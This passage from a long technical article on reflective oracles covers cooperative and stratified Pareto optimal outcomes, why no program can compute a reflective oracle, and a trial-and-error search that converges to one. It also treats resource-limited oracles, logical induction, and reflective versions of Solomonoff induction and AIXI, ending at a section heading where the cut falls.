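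A later version of the definition requires the utilities of players who don't depend on the improving player to stay the same. Neither of its last two conditions protects a player who, like player 3, depends on the improving player when the improving player doesn't depend on them. This answers the objection that the two conditions together protect everyone, which would make a stratified improvement just an ordinary Pareto improvement that meets extra conditions.

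A stratified optimum always exists when there are finitely many players. To construct one, we start with a group of players who depend only on one another and choose a Pareto optimum for them. We then fix their strategies and do the same for a group that depends only on its own members and on players whose strategies are already fixed, continuing until everyone has a strategy. Later choices cannot affect whether earlier ones were optimal, because the earlier players don't depend on the later ones. The post gives the full proof.

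### Chains with no first player

The method needs a group to start from, and among infinitely many players there may not be one. The third post gives an example with a player for every integer. Player i chooses a probability rᵢ and wants it to be as high as possible. It considers an outcome fair if rᵢ is half of the previous player's probability, rᵢ₋₁, or if rᵢ₋₁ is 0, whatever rᵢ is.

An outcome that is fair to everyone is either all zeros or a row of zeros followed by a positive number that halves at every later step. Suppose player 5 is the first with a positive probability and has set it to 1. Player 4 could then switch from 0 to 1. Player 5 would drop to ½, but player 4 doesn't depend on player 5, so this is a stratified improvement. Player 3 could then do the same to player 4, and so on without end, so no outcome is stratified Pareto optimal for everyone.

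The post therefore weakens the requirement. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for a player if outcomes that are stratified optimal for that player come arbitrarily close to it. The outcome must meet this condition for every player, but the nearby outcomes may differ from player to player, so the condition can be met even though no outcome is optimal for everyone. The post uses compactness to prove that such an outcome exists. For every finite set of players, some outcome meets the condition for all players in the set, so some outcome meets it for all players.

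In the chain, the only outcome that qualifies is all zeros, which is also the worst possible outcome for every player. Player 4, for instance, cannot improve if player 3's probability is tiny but positive, because player 4 is then limited to half of it, and such outcomes can be arbitrarily close to all zeros. The post defends the definition by arguing that players have only continuous access to one another's strategies, so a violation should count only if someone can point out an improvement in a continuous way. This reasonably describes what the players can detect, but "optimal" then means very little in games like this one. If the chain has a first player, the ordinary stratified optimum exists, with probabilities 1, ½, ¼ and so on.

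### When one player depends on another

A more serious weakness is that any dependence counts in full, however small. A commenter on the third post modified the example so that player 3 must choose either player 1 or player 2 and give that player an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of utility. Everyone's utility now depends on everyone's actions, and the payoffs still sum to zero. Every outcome with p = q is therefore optimal again, although players 1 and 2 have almost no reason to care about player 3. Garrabrant agreed and said the group had not worked out how to deal with this.

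Another comment, on a copy of the *Cooperative Oracles* post, suggests measuring one player's dependence on another by swing, the difference between the highest and lowest utility that the second player's choice can give the first. Player 1's dependence on player 2 would be 2, and its dependence on player 3 only 10⁻¹⁰. This separates the two cases well, but someone would still have to define an optimum that uses these numbers. A simple cutoff would bring back the same problem when a dependence is just above it.

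A further difficulty is that a machine's dependence on other players is determined by how its code is written. Player 1 could include a pointless query about player 3 and ignore the answer. Its behavior would be the same, but player 3's preferences would now count. Player 1 could also hide a dependence by running another player's code instead of querying the oracle about it. Players who all query one another cannot do this for every query, because the simulation would never end. Garrabrant called the definition clunky and hoped that better accounts of dependence would lead to better cooperative oracles.

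### From strategies back to oracles

The proofs in the second and third posts are about strategies in a game, while a cooperative oracle has to answer queries about every machine. Garrabrant planned to define cooperative oracles and prove that they exist later in the series, but stopped because a coauthor was writing the work up as a formal paper. When a reader asked years later whether the paper had appeared, Garrabrant pointed only to someone else's continuation of the work.

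The existence argument carries over, though only a sketch of it is public. Some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all machines. It is also fully stratified optimal for any finite group of players who query only one another, which covers most games of interest. As before, the proof starts with the groups that depend on nobody else, but at each step it narrows a set of oracles instead of a set of strategies.

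It is harder to show that every outcome that is fair to all the players comes from some reflective oracle. The known result covers finitely many players who have finitely many actions, always halt and query only one another, and its proof has been left out of the public account. It also requires each player's strategy to vary continuously with the others' strategies. A best-response player in Matching Pennies doesn't meet this condition, because its choice jumps from heads to tails as the opponent's probability passes ½. (The theorem that matches oracles to Nash equilibria covers such players separately.)

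Without the continuity condition, players could have a convex set of acceptable responses, and something would have to determine which response they play. The oracle's randomization at a tie could do this, but the responses it produces may not form a convex set. Suppose player A flips a fair coin, and player B queries the oracle about A at threshold ½. If the answer is 0, B plays move 3. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query and plays move 1 if the second answer is 1, or move 2 if it is 0. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Since A's probability is exactly at the threshold, x can be any value from 0 to 1. B can then always play move 1 (x = 1) or always play move 3 (x = 0), but can't mix the two evenly, because any x between 0 and 1 also gives move 2 a positive probability.

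| x | Move 1: x² | Move 2: x(1 − x) | Move 3: 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| about 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

The average of the first two rows is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. Move 1 has a probability of 62.5% only when x is about 0.79, but the other two probabilities then don't match the average, as the last row shows, so no reflective oracle produces it. This doesn't affect the sketched existence result, but it rules out the simplest way of turning an arbitrary fair outcome into an oracle.

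### Reaching an optimum without a cooperative oracle

A cooperative oracle supplies the players with a good outcome. *Distributed Cooperation* describes how players might find one themselves. The procedure divides the space of joint strategies into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by its own utility at their center points, breaking ties in favor of the cell that is better for the others. The players then rule out cells in rounds. A player rules out a cell by adopting a response rule under which it would never play its part of any outcome in that cell.

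In each round, the procedure randomly divides the cells already ruled out among the players, and each player must keep its share excluded. A player may also rule out more cells, but must start with the ones it likes least. The rounds continue until one cell is left. That cell must be Pareto optimal among the cells, because every player would rank any cell that improved on it higher, so no player could have ruled out the better cell first.

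The harder part is to show that the players never get stuck while at least two cells are left. These cells must differ in at least one player's strategy, and the proof uses this to find a player who can remove its least favorite cell by steering toward its own part of another remaining cell. This requires a suitable division of the excluded cells, which the random assignment will eventually produce.

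A commenter found that comparing cells by their centers can seriously misrepresent the actual game. Suppose the procedure ends at a cell whose center gives three players 2, 2 and 3. Another cell might have a center worth 100, 100 and 2.9999999 and contain a nearby point worth 100, 100 and 3. That point is far better for the first two players and no worse for the third, but the procedure can still end at the first cell because the third player slightly prefers its center. Smaller cells may not help, since an arbitrarily small difference between centers can still lead to an arbitrarily large loss.

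The post's author accepted this and proposed a weaker guarantee, that no other outcome improves every player's payoff by more than some small amount. The author promised a proof but did not include it. Even if proved, the guarantee would allow payoffs of 2, 2 and 3 when 100, 100 and 3 are available, because the third player gains nothing from the change.

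## Computing and approximating a reflective oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers to an accuracy chosen in advance, but a program can make a series of guesses that converge to the answers of one particular reflective oracle. Two other proposals give up part of what the oracle offers to be computable.

### Four grades of computability

The oracle's answers are probabilities, so to compute the oracle is to compute numbers. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four degrees of success.

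| Term | What a program must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Output the exact value and stop | The nth prime number |
| Estimable | Output a value within any error chosen in advance, and stop | The square root of 2 |
| Lower semicomputable | Output a series of values that never falls and converges to the right one | The probability that a coin-flipping program outputs 1 |
| Limit-computable | Output a series of values that converges to the right one, rising or falling on the way | Whether exactly one of two given programs halts (1 for yes, 0 for no) |

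In the third example, we run the program on every sequence of coin flips for more and more steps, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to the output 1. The total never falls, but even if it has stayed at 0.3 for a year, a very long run may still output 1 and raise it.

In the fourth example, the guess starts at 0, changes to 1 when one program halts, and returns to 0 if the other halts too. It changes at most twice, but while it is 1, we may be unable to tell whether it will change again. Leike and colleagues compare a program that revises its guesses in this way to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever the user stops it. Kusum notes that the next-bit probabilities of ordinary Solomonoff induction are in general only limit-computable. Each is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approximate only from below, so the estimate of the ratio can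 rise or fall.

Some of a reflective oracle's answer probabilities are irrational, so the natural question is whether they are estimable. (Many papers say "computable" when they mean this.)

### Why no program can compute one

Suppose a program could estimate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities. We could then use it to guess the output of any ordinary program M that outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. We would estimate, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about M at threshold ½, then guess 1 if the estimate is above ½ and 0 otherwise.

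If M outputs 1, the oracle must always answer 1, so the estimate is at least ⅔ and the guess is right. If M outputs 0, the estimate is at most ⅓ and the guess is also right. If M runs forever, we still get a guess, but it means nothing. Scott Aaronson named this task the Consistent Guessing Problem in *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines* and gave a short proof that no program can solve it.

The proof uses the same trick as program D in the first section, which runs a predictor on its own code and outputs the opposite of the prediction. The trick works even against a predictor that only has to be right about programs that finish. So no program can guess consistently, and therefore none can estimate the oracle.

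A program that flips coins cannot produce each of the oracle's answers with the right probability either. If it could, we could add up the probabilities of its runs that end in 1 and of those that end in 0 until the two sums together came close to 1, which would give the estimate we have just ruled out.

The program D never queries the oracle, so the obstacle to computing a reflective oracle is that we cannot tell in general which programs halt. This obstacle would remain even if no machine queried the oracle about itself. A program can find consistent answers to a finite list of queries by solving the game that Fallenstein and colleagues construct, if the machines in those queries always halt, make a limited number of oracle calls and query the oracle only about one another.

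Consistent guessing is still easier than deciding whether programs halt. A machine with a halting oracle can guess consistently, since it can predict any ordinary program. Jessica Taylor proved in *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* that no single program can decide halting correctly whichever consistent guesser it consults. If a machine halts no matter which consistent guesser it uses, a program can eventually find a proof of this, so a halting oracle can decide whether such a proof exists. Suppose one program could decide halting with any consistent guesser. We could then rewrite every machine that uses a halting oracle to use a guesser instead. A halting oracle could therefore decide which machines with halting oracles halt, but Turing's argument shows that this is impossible.

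A commenter on Taylor's post traced the result to the low basis theorem in computability theory, which also applies to reflective oracles. The theorem implies that some reflective oracles are weak enough that an ordinary halting oracle can decide which machines that query them halt.

### Finding an oracle by trial and error

Leike and colleagues described a search whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues later refined it. The search numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it uses tables that list answer probabilities for only the first k queries, each a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. At stage 3, for example, each of the three probabilities has nine possible values (0, ⅛, ¼ and so on up to 1), so there are 729 possible tables.

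To test a table, the search runs the machines named in the first k queries with the table in place of the oracle. The table's entries are rounded, so the test allows a margin of error. If the entry for a query is v, the machine receives the answer 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, where a negative number counts as zero. With the remaining probability, the test abandons the run. It also abandons any run that lasts more than k steps or sends a query that is not yet in the table.

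An abandoned run produces no output, so the test tends to underestimate how often a machine outputs 1 and how often it outputs 0. It rejects a table only if even these low estimates contradict it. For a query about M at threshold p, this happens in two cases:

- The estimate of P(M = 1) is above p, but the table's entry is not 1.
- The estimate of P(M = 0) is above 1 − p, but the table's entry is not 0.

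Only finitely many sequences of coin flips matter in k steps, so the test always finishes.

We can try this on the earlier machine that queries the oracle about itself at threshold ½, then outputs 1 with probability 0.9 after the answer 0 and 0.2 after the answer 1. A reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability 4/7, or about 0.5714. At stage 3, suppose the table's entry is ¼. The machine then receives 1 with probability ⅛ and 0 with probability ⅝, and the test estimates that it outputs 1 with probability 0.9 × ⅝ + 0.2 × ⅛ = 0.5875. This is above ½, so the entry would have to be 1, and the test rejects the table. If we ignore the time the machine takes to run, these entries pass:

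| Stage | Entries that pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375, 0.5, 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.531, 0.563, 0.594 |
| 10 | 0.5703, 0.5713, 0.5723 |

The search starts with a table for one query that passes the test, then tries to extend it to two queries, and so on. An extension of a stage-k table adds one query and may change each old entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes, the search goes back a stage and tries a different table.

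The search never runs out of tables because the fixed-point proof guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers at every stage gives an endless chain of tables that all pass. Leike and colleagues call their argument a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist, but this step relies on the earlier, non-constructive proof.

Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The search eventually settles on a table for stage 1, then for stage 2, and so on. Once the table for stage k is final, later changes to any of its entries add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵏ, so every entry converges.

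The limit is a reflective oracle because the test's low estimates rise toward the true probabilities. If P(M = 1) is above p, then from some stage on the estimate is also above p and the test forces the entry to be 1. The argument for 0 is the same.

The 2016 version used a margin half as large, which is slightly too small for this argument. An entry of ½ at stage 1 may become ¼ at stage 2. Under the smaller margin, the machine's chance of receiving a 1 would then fall from ¼ to ⅛, so the estimates might not rise steadily. The 2025 version's margin prevents this.

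Wyeth and colleagues also added tests that make the result a step reflective oracle and allow more than two output symbols. For each machine and symbol, the entries may not rise as the threshold rises, and at most one of them may lie strictly between 0 and 1. The entries for different symbols must also allow cutoffs that add up to 1. If a machine has three possible outputs and the table's entry at threshold ¼ is 0 for each of them, the cutoffs could total at most ¾, so the search rejects the table.

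### What "in the limit" withholds

A user can stop the search at any time and read the current table, but cannot tell whether its entries are close to their final values. Suppose an early query, with threshold ½, is about a program that runs for a trillion steps and then outputs 0. The search may choose 1 as the answer, and nothing will contradict this until stage one trillion. The search must then return to the early stage where it chose 1 and rebuild everything after it, which may change its answers about other machines that query the oracle about this program.

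No program can work out, for every query, a stage after which the search keeps the entry within ⅓ of its final value. If one could, we could use it to guess consistently, which is impossible. The search is also enormous, with about 10³⁰ possible tables at stage 10 alone, although it need not visit them all. Leike and colleagues suggest that practical methods could be derived from their result, but this search is far from practical because it has no error bound at any finite time.

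The numbering of the queries and the order in which the search tries tables determine which one of the many possible oracles it approaches. Two players who run the same version of the search therefore approach the same oracle, but they may act on different answers if they stop at different times.

### What the approximated oracle can do

Leike and colleagues use the search to prove the result mentioned earlier, that no single procedure decides halting with every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work with the oracle that the search approaches. A machine with this oracle could then get definite answers to halting questions, including whether the search will ever again change a given entry by more than a small amount. It could run the search until the entry about itself was within ⅓ of its final value, then output the opposite of what that entry predicted. This machine would always halt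 with a definite output, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, which is a contradiction.

Programs with a reflective oracle can estimate every measure that ordinary programs can, and more. One example is the distribution of a random sequence whose nth bit is 1 with probability equal to the oracle's cutoff for the nth ordinary program. A program with the oracle can find each cutoff by binary search. No ordinary program can estimate this measure, because a program that could estimate the cutoffs would again be a consistent guesser.

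If the oracle is limit-computable, then so are the next-symbol probabilities of every measure that programs can estimate with it. The original existence proof did not suggest this upper limit, and Wyeth and colleagues call the result surprising.

Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. As we saw, an oracle's answers about a looping machine can encode any measure. There are more measures than programs, so for some of these oracles, no program's guesses converge to the oracle's answers. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any non-estimable measure is available with every reflective oracle.

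### Oracles that answer only about fast programs

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes an oracle that has to be right only about programs that finish quickly. A simple time limit is not enough. Suppose, for example, that each query includes a number n, and the oracle must be right about any machine that finishes within n³ steps. We can then write a machine that simulates a target program for n steps and outputs the result if the target has finished. If the target hasn't finished, the machine queries the oracle about a copy of itself with 2ⁿ in place of n, and outputs the answer.

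Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n steps, so every copy stays within its own limit. But if the first copy simulates 10 steps, the second simulates 1,024 and the third simulates 2¹⁰²⁴, which is more than enough to finish a program that runs for a trillion steps. The oracle would have to be right about the output of every program that halts, so no program could compute it.

The post therefore fixes a budget at the start, based on the size of the original input. Every machine that the original one queries about, directly or through a chain of other machines, must keep its running time and query lengths within this budget. If any of them exceeds it, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many queries are short enough, so only finitely many machines are involved, and a program can look for an equilibrium among them.

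The post argues that these oracles are still powerful, because a program with a modest time limit can use one to get the result of a much longer computation, as long as that computation needs little memory. A machine simulates a few steps and then queries the oracle about a second machine that continues from there. The second machine does the same, and so on until the last machine outputs the result. If the oracle's answers are correct, they pass this result back along the chain to the first machine.

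A single query can also determine whether a puzzle has a solution, if a program can check solutions within the budget. Suppose a machine flips 20 coins to write down a possible solution, then outputs 1 if that solution is correct. If a solution exists, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, and otherwise it never does. A query at threshold 2⁻²¹ distinguishes the two cases. A threshold of 0 would not work, because when there is no solution the probability equals the threshold and the oracle could give either answer.

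An ordinary program would need a lot of computation to produce the oracle's answers, because it would have to solve all these problems itself. There are also about two quadrillion possible queries of up to 50 bits, and the program would have to jointly find the answers to queries about machines that refer to one another.

The theory is at an early stage. The post's author worked out the results in about two hours and hoped they would lead to a reflective version of AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on running time and program length. Commenters found the proof of the memory result unclear and the existence argument not yet rigorous, though one expected the existence argument to hold. They also noted that nobody had shown an upper limit on what the oracles can do.

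### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program, called a logical inductor, that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities over time. The sentences include claims about the results of long computations and about the program's own probabilities. Unlike a reflective oracle, or the reflective universal inductor in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a logical inductor is an ordinary algorithm, though far too slow for practical use.

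The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Roughly, the prices must be good enough that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. The method values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the rules of logic for "and", "or" and "not" and with what has been proved so far. A sentence that nobody can prove or refute can therefore keep a price above 0. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if the market simply paid out when someone proved a sentence, the prices would measure whether sentences are provable.

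For each day, consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 0.8. If the prices stayed at 0.7, every sentence would be true, and a trader could gain 0.3 per share by buying one each day. If they stayed at 0.9, every sentence would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The prices must therefore converge to 0.8.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to making a prediction about a brain scanner that reads how strongly you believe that prediction. Your belief moves so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will read it as above or below 80%, and you think the prediction is about 80% likely to be true.

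A reflective oracle also leads to a probability of 0.8 for a machine that queries it about the machine's own output at threshold 0.8 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle answers 0 with probability 0.8, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.8. These probabilities are exact from the first query. The logical inductor guarantees only that its prices will eventually come close to 0.8 and stay there, with no guarantee of when, so the price on any particular day could be 0.3.

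The same is true of ordinary programs. If a program outputs 1 after a trillion steps, a reflective oracle answers correctly at once, while a logical inductor's price for "this program outputs 1" converges to 1 gradually. The price may get close to 1 long before the inductor could have run the program, because the inductor learns patterns in the results of similar computations if a program can generate those patterns in polynomial time. A player with a reflective oracle and a correct model of the game can choose a best response in the first round, but a player that relies on a logical inductor may have to play for a long time before its predictions are accurate.

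## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

A predictor usually has to learn from what it observes, unlike a player that already has a correct model of its game. Solomonoff induction is the best-known mathematical ideal of this kind of learning, but it cannot learn about a world that reacts to its forecasts. Fallenstein and colleagues used a reflective oracle to define a version that can learn about such a world.

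### Solomonoff induction and what it leaves out

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one bit at a time. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs bits, possibly using coin flips, and each extra bit of program length halves its prior probability. The predictor weights each hypothesis by its prior times the probability it assigned to the bits seen so far, then takes the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts for the next bit.

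Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a program that always outputs 1, with equal priors. Three 1s in a row have probability ⅛ under the coin and 1 under the program. After seeing them, the predictor gives the hypotheses weights of 1/9 and 8/9, so its predicted probability of another 1 is 1/9 × ½ + 8/9 = 17/18. With all programs included, the predictor tends to give a higher probability to whichever next bit makes the whole sequence easier to compress. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes this as a simplicity bias in line with Occam's razor.

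A predictor dominates a hypothesis if it always gives the data at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives. A mixture dominates all its hypotheses, because one with prior weight w contributes at least w times its own probability to the total. A hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ therefore never gives the data more than 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability the mixture gives, however long the sequence grows. If the hypothesis were true and the mixture's forecasts kept differing from the true probabilities by some fixed amount, the ratio would eventually exceed this limit. So if the hypothesis is true, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

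Ideally, the mixture would include exactly the programs that always produce a next bit, but no program can list them. Solomonoff induction also includes programs that sometimes fail to produce one, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives the standard result that a program can approximate the mixture from below but cannot compute it. The mixture's forecasts are in general only limit-computable.

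No program can therefore run the predictor and react to its forecasts. As jessicata explained, an environment containing a Solomonoff inductor is uncomputable, so the guarantee of accuracy no longer applies.

Replacing Solomonoff induction with a computable predictor would not help, because a program like D in the first section could estimate its forecasts to within 0.1 and always output the bit that looks less likely. The predictor gives each of these bits a probability of at most 0.6, so it gives the first 100 bits a probability of at most 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. The hypothesis that describes the program gives them a probability of 1. The ratio of the predictor's probability to the hypothesis's approaches zero as the program outputs more bits, so the predictor does not dominate this hypothesis.

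Kusum notes that a stronger deterministic oracle does not help either, because it also enlarges the class of hypotheses the predictor has to dominate.

### A mixture that belongs to its own class

With a reflective oracle, the predictor doesn't have to determine which machines halt. We can treat every probabilistic oracle machine as a program that reads the bits so far and outputs the next one, and use its completion as a hypothesis. These hypotheses form the reflective class, which contains every computable probability distribution over sequences. We can list its members, and a program with the oracle can compute their probabilities to any desired accuracy.

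Fallenstein and colleagues combined these hypotheses by rejection sampling. Their predictor works as follows:

1. Choose a machine at random, using the prior weights.
2. Use the oracle to find the probability that the machine's completion gives to the bits seen so far.
3. Keep the machine with that probability, and otherwise return to step 1.
4. Use the machine that was kept to sample the next bit.

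In the example with three 1s, the procedure keeps the coin one time in eight and the other program every time, so it ends with the other program eight times as often, as it should. The procedure halts with probability 1 and needs only coin flips and the oracle. It is therefore a probabilistic oracle machine, and its forecasts are one of the hypotheses in its own mixture.

The method requires weights that a program can estimate. The usual simplicity weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest description of the hypothesis. A program can search for shorter descriptions but may never confirm that it has found the shortest, so it can only approximate the weights from below. The weights also add up to less than 1, and no program can estimate the difference. A commenter on *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* pointed out that rejection sampling does not work with such weights.

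### The program that consults its own completion

Wyeth and colleagues solved this problem with a program Q that uses its own forecasts in its calculations. Let m(x) be the mixture's probability for a string x, which is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to x. The mixture's forecast for a bit a after x would be m(xa)/m(x). A program with the oracle can approximate m(xa) and m(x) from below, but its estimate of the ratio may fall if its estimate of m(x) is still rising. The program therefore cannot sample from the forecast, because it may already have output the bit with too high a probability by the time the estimate falls.

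Q avoids this by dividing by a number that it can find to any accuracy. Let q(x) be the probability that Q's own completion gives to x. When Q receives x, it does the following:

1. It rebuilds its own source code.
2. It finds q(x) by binary search, multiplying the completed probabilities of the successive bits of x. The queries are about Q, but Q never runs itself.
3. It approximates m(x0)/q(x) and m(x1)/q(x) from below.
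4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. As the two estimates rise, Q assigns more and more of the interval from 0 to 1 to the corresponding bits. It outputs a bit when its number falls in a part assigned to that bit, and otherwise runs forever.

The oracle then completes Q, and this completion is the predictor. Q outputs a after x with probability m(xa)/q(x), and completion can only raise this probability. Therefore

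q(xa) ≥ q(x) · m(xa)/q(x) = m(xa).

The unknown q(x) cancels. The predictor gives every string at least the probability that the mixture gives it, so it dominates every hypothesis in the class. The same inequality ensures that the two parts in step 4 fit in the interval, since their total length is m(x)/q(x), which is at most 1 because q(x) is at least m(x). The induction starts from the empty string, where q is 1 and m is at most 1.

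Suppose the coin and the program that always outputs 1 each have weight ¼, and the other half of the prior is missing. At the first bit, Q outputs 1 with probability ⅜ and 0 with probability ⅛, and runs forever with probability ½. The oracle has to divide the missing half between the two bits. If it raises the probability of 1 to 0.6, then after a first 1, Q outputs 1 with probability (5/16)/0.6, or about 0.52, and 0 with probability (1/16)/0.6, or about 0.10.

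At this point the mixture favors 1 over 0 by five to one, but the completed forecast for 1 may be as low as 0.52. The completion resembles Solomonoff's method for rescaling probabilities that sum to less than 1, except that it may not preserve their ratio. Early forecasts can therefore be somewhat arbitrary, but later ones still converge if the true hypothesis is in the class, because convergence requires only dominance.

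### Learning about a contrary world

Fallenstein and colleagues gave the example of a world that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability. This world can query the oracle about the predictor at threshold ½ and output the opposite of the answer. It is an oracle machine that always halts, so it is in the reflective class and the predictor eventually learns to predict it.

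For example, suppose a predictor has two hypotheses: the contrary world, with weight 0.1, and a hypothesis that gives 1 a probability of 0.8 every time, with weight 0.9. The forecast for 1 is then at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the oracle answers 1 and the contrary world outputs 0. The first hypothesis assigned probability 1 to this 0 and the second assigned 0.2, so the odds in favor of the first rise fivefold, from 1:9 to 5:9. The forecast for 1 is still above ½, so the world outputs 0 again, which raises the odds to 25:9.

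The contrary world now has a weight of 25/34, which is enough for its output to decide whether the forecast is above or below ½. As with the contrary machine, the oracle must therefore answer at random, here so that the contrary world outputs 1 with probability 0.392. The forecast is then

25/34 × 0.392 + 9/34 × 0.8 = ½.

As the weight of the contrary world approaches 1, its probability of outputting 1 also approaches ½.

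We can also bound how often the full predictor is wrong about such a world. If the true hypothesis has weight 2⁻ᴷ, dominance implies that the expected sum of the squared forecast errors is at most (K ln 2)/2. Whenever the forecast probability of 1 is not exactly ½, the contrary world is certain to output the bit with the lower forecast probability, so the error is more than ½ and its square is more than ¼. For K = 100, the expected number of forecasts that differ from ½ is therefore less than 139 over the entire infinite sequence.

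### Planning among equals

Reflective AIXI extends this predictor to an agent that acts. In each round, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are environments. As *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* explains, an environment can be a machine that reads all past actions and observations, and any bits of the next observation already produced, then outputs the next bit.

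To plan, the agent considers every percept that might follow each action, its best next action after each percept, and so on. It averages over the percepts using the mixture's probabilities and takes the maximum over its own actions. As in the games with many rounds, it can ignore rewards that are far enough away. If each round's reward counts 90% as much as the previous round's, the rewards after the next 50 rounds make up at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the greatest possible total. With two actions and two percepts per round, 50 rounds have about 10³⁰ possible futures, but the model puts no limit on computation. The agent then settles ties between actions by querying the oracle, as the players of Nash equilibria do.

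The whole agent is thus an oracle machine, and an environment can run it as a component. For example, an environment might receive the agent's action in Matching Pennies, run a second reflective AIXI to get the opponent's action, and return the payoff. This environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes, ordinary AIXI is not even limit-computable, so no environment in its class can run a copy of it.

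Reflective AIXI is inside its own environment only in a limited sense. The environment may contain exact copies of the agent, but it receives the agent's own action as an input and does not predict it. The two affect each other only by exchanging actions and percepts, and a reflective oracle does not by itself remove this separation between agent and environment. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) points out that an agent of AIXI's type cannot natively consider that the environment might change the agent's source code.

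*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nonetheless calls reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can include the true environment even when that environment contains equally powerful agents, and a program can approximate the agent if its oracle is limit-computable. The paper calls the lack of computational limits a serious weakness because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

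### Learning part of a pattern

Convergence to the true probabilities requires a hypothesis that describes the whole sequence. But in some sequences, only some bits follow a rule. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits come from a source that no program can model. A good learner should still discover the rule for the even-numbered bits.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to do so. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) constructs a sequence that follows this rule, using the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below 1 by at least some fixed amount. Part of the problem is that the predictor's forecasts can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the predictor learns every computable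 rule of this kind.

Kusum proved in 2026 that the reflective predictor also learns such rules. The proof relies on a closure property of the reflective class, which contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the forecasts of any member. The predictor is itself a member, so changing some of its forecasts by a computable rule gives another hypothesis in the class, which the predictor dominates.

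For the repeating rule, the new hypothesis copies the predictor's forecasts at odd positions and gives the repeated bit a probability of 1 at even positions. Neither gains an advantage at odd positions, whatever produces those bits, because their forecasts there are identical. At even positions, the hypothesis gains whenever the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below 1. Suppose the rule's description and the constant overhead come to 100 bits, so that the hypothesis's lead can never exceed a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit at an even position a probability of 0.9 or less, the lead grows by a factor of at least 1/0.9, so this can happen at most 657 times.

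The theorem also covers rules that only give a range for the next bit's probability. For example, a rule might require the probability of a 1 to be at least 0.7 after two 1s in a row, and allow any probability otherwise. The comparison hypothesis now moves the predictor's forecast to the nearest permitted value. If the forecast is 0.5 when the rule applies, the hypothesis uses 0.7, which does better on average under any true probability that obeys the rule.

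If a forecast lies a distance d outside the permitted range, the comparison hypothesis gains at least 2d² on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the factor by which its lead grows. In the example, d is 0.2. The gain is at least 0.08, and about 0.082 if the true probability is 0.7. Dominance limits the total gain to (K + C) ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the permitted ranges and C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the coding system. Therefore, for any error ε,

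expected number of forecasts more than ε outside the range ≤ (K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²).

If K + C is 100 bits and ε is 0.1, the limit is 69.3/0.02, or about 3,466 violations. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises it to about 347,000. The limit does not depend on how the unrestricted bits arise. It restricts the number of violations but not when they occur, so a few thousand could be spread over a very long time. Because C has no stated value, the example illustrates the formula but does not show how fast the predictor learns a particular rule.

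The result extends to rules about several future bits, such as "at least one of the next seven bits will be a 1." For rules about the next m bits, the limit is m times as large, after adding log₂ m bits, rounded up, to the description length. The proof splits the sequence into blocks of m bits in each of the m possible ways and applies the earlier argument to each. For m = 7, with the other numbers unchanged, the limit is about 25,000.

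Vanessa Kosoy had already built a forecaster that learns from incomplete models of this kind. Kusum's theorem shows that the reflective form of Solomonoff induction learns the range rules without being designed for them. The theorem also settles a question Lattimore and colleagues asked about rules that give exact probabilities for selected bits, but only for the reflective predictor. The question remains open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

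### Calibration on every sequence

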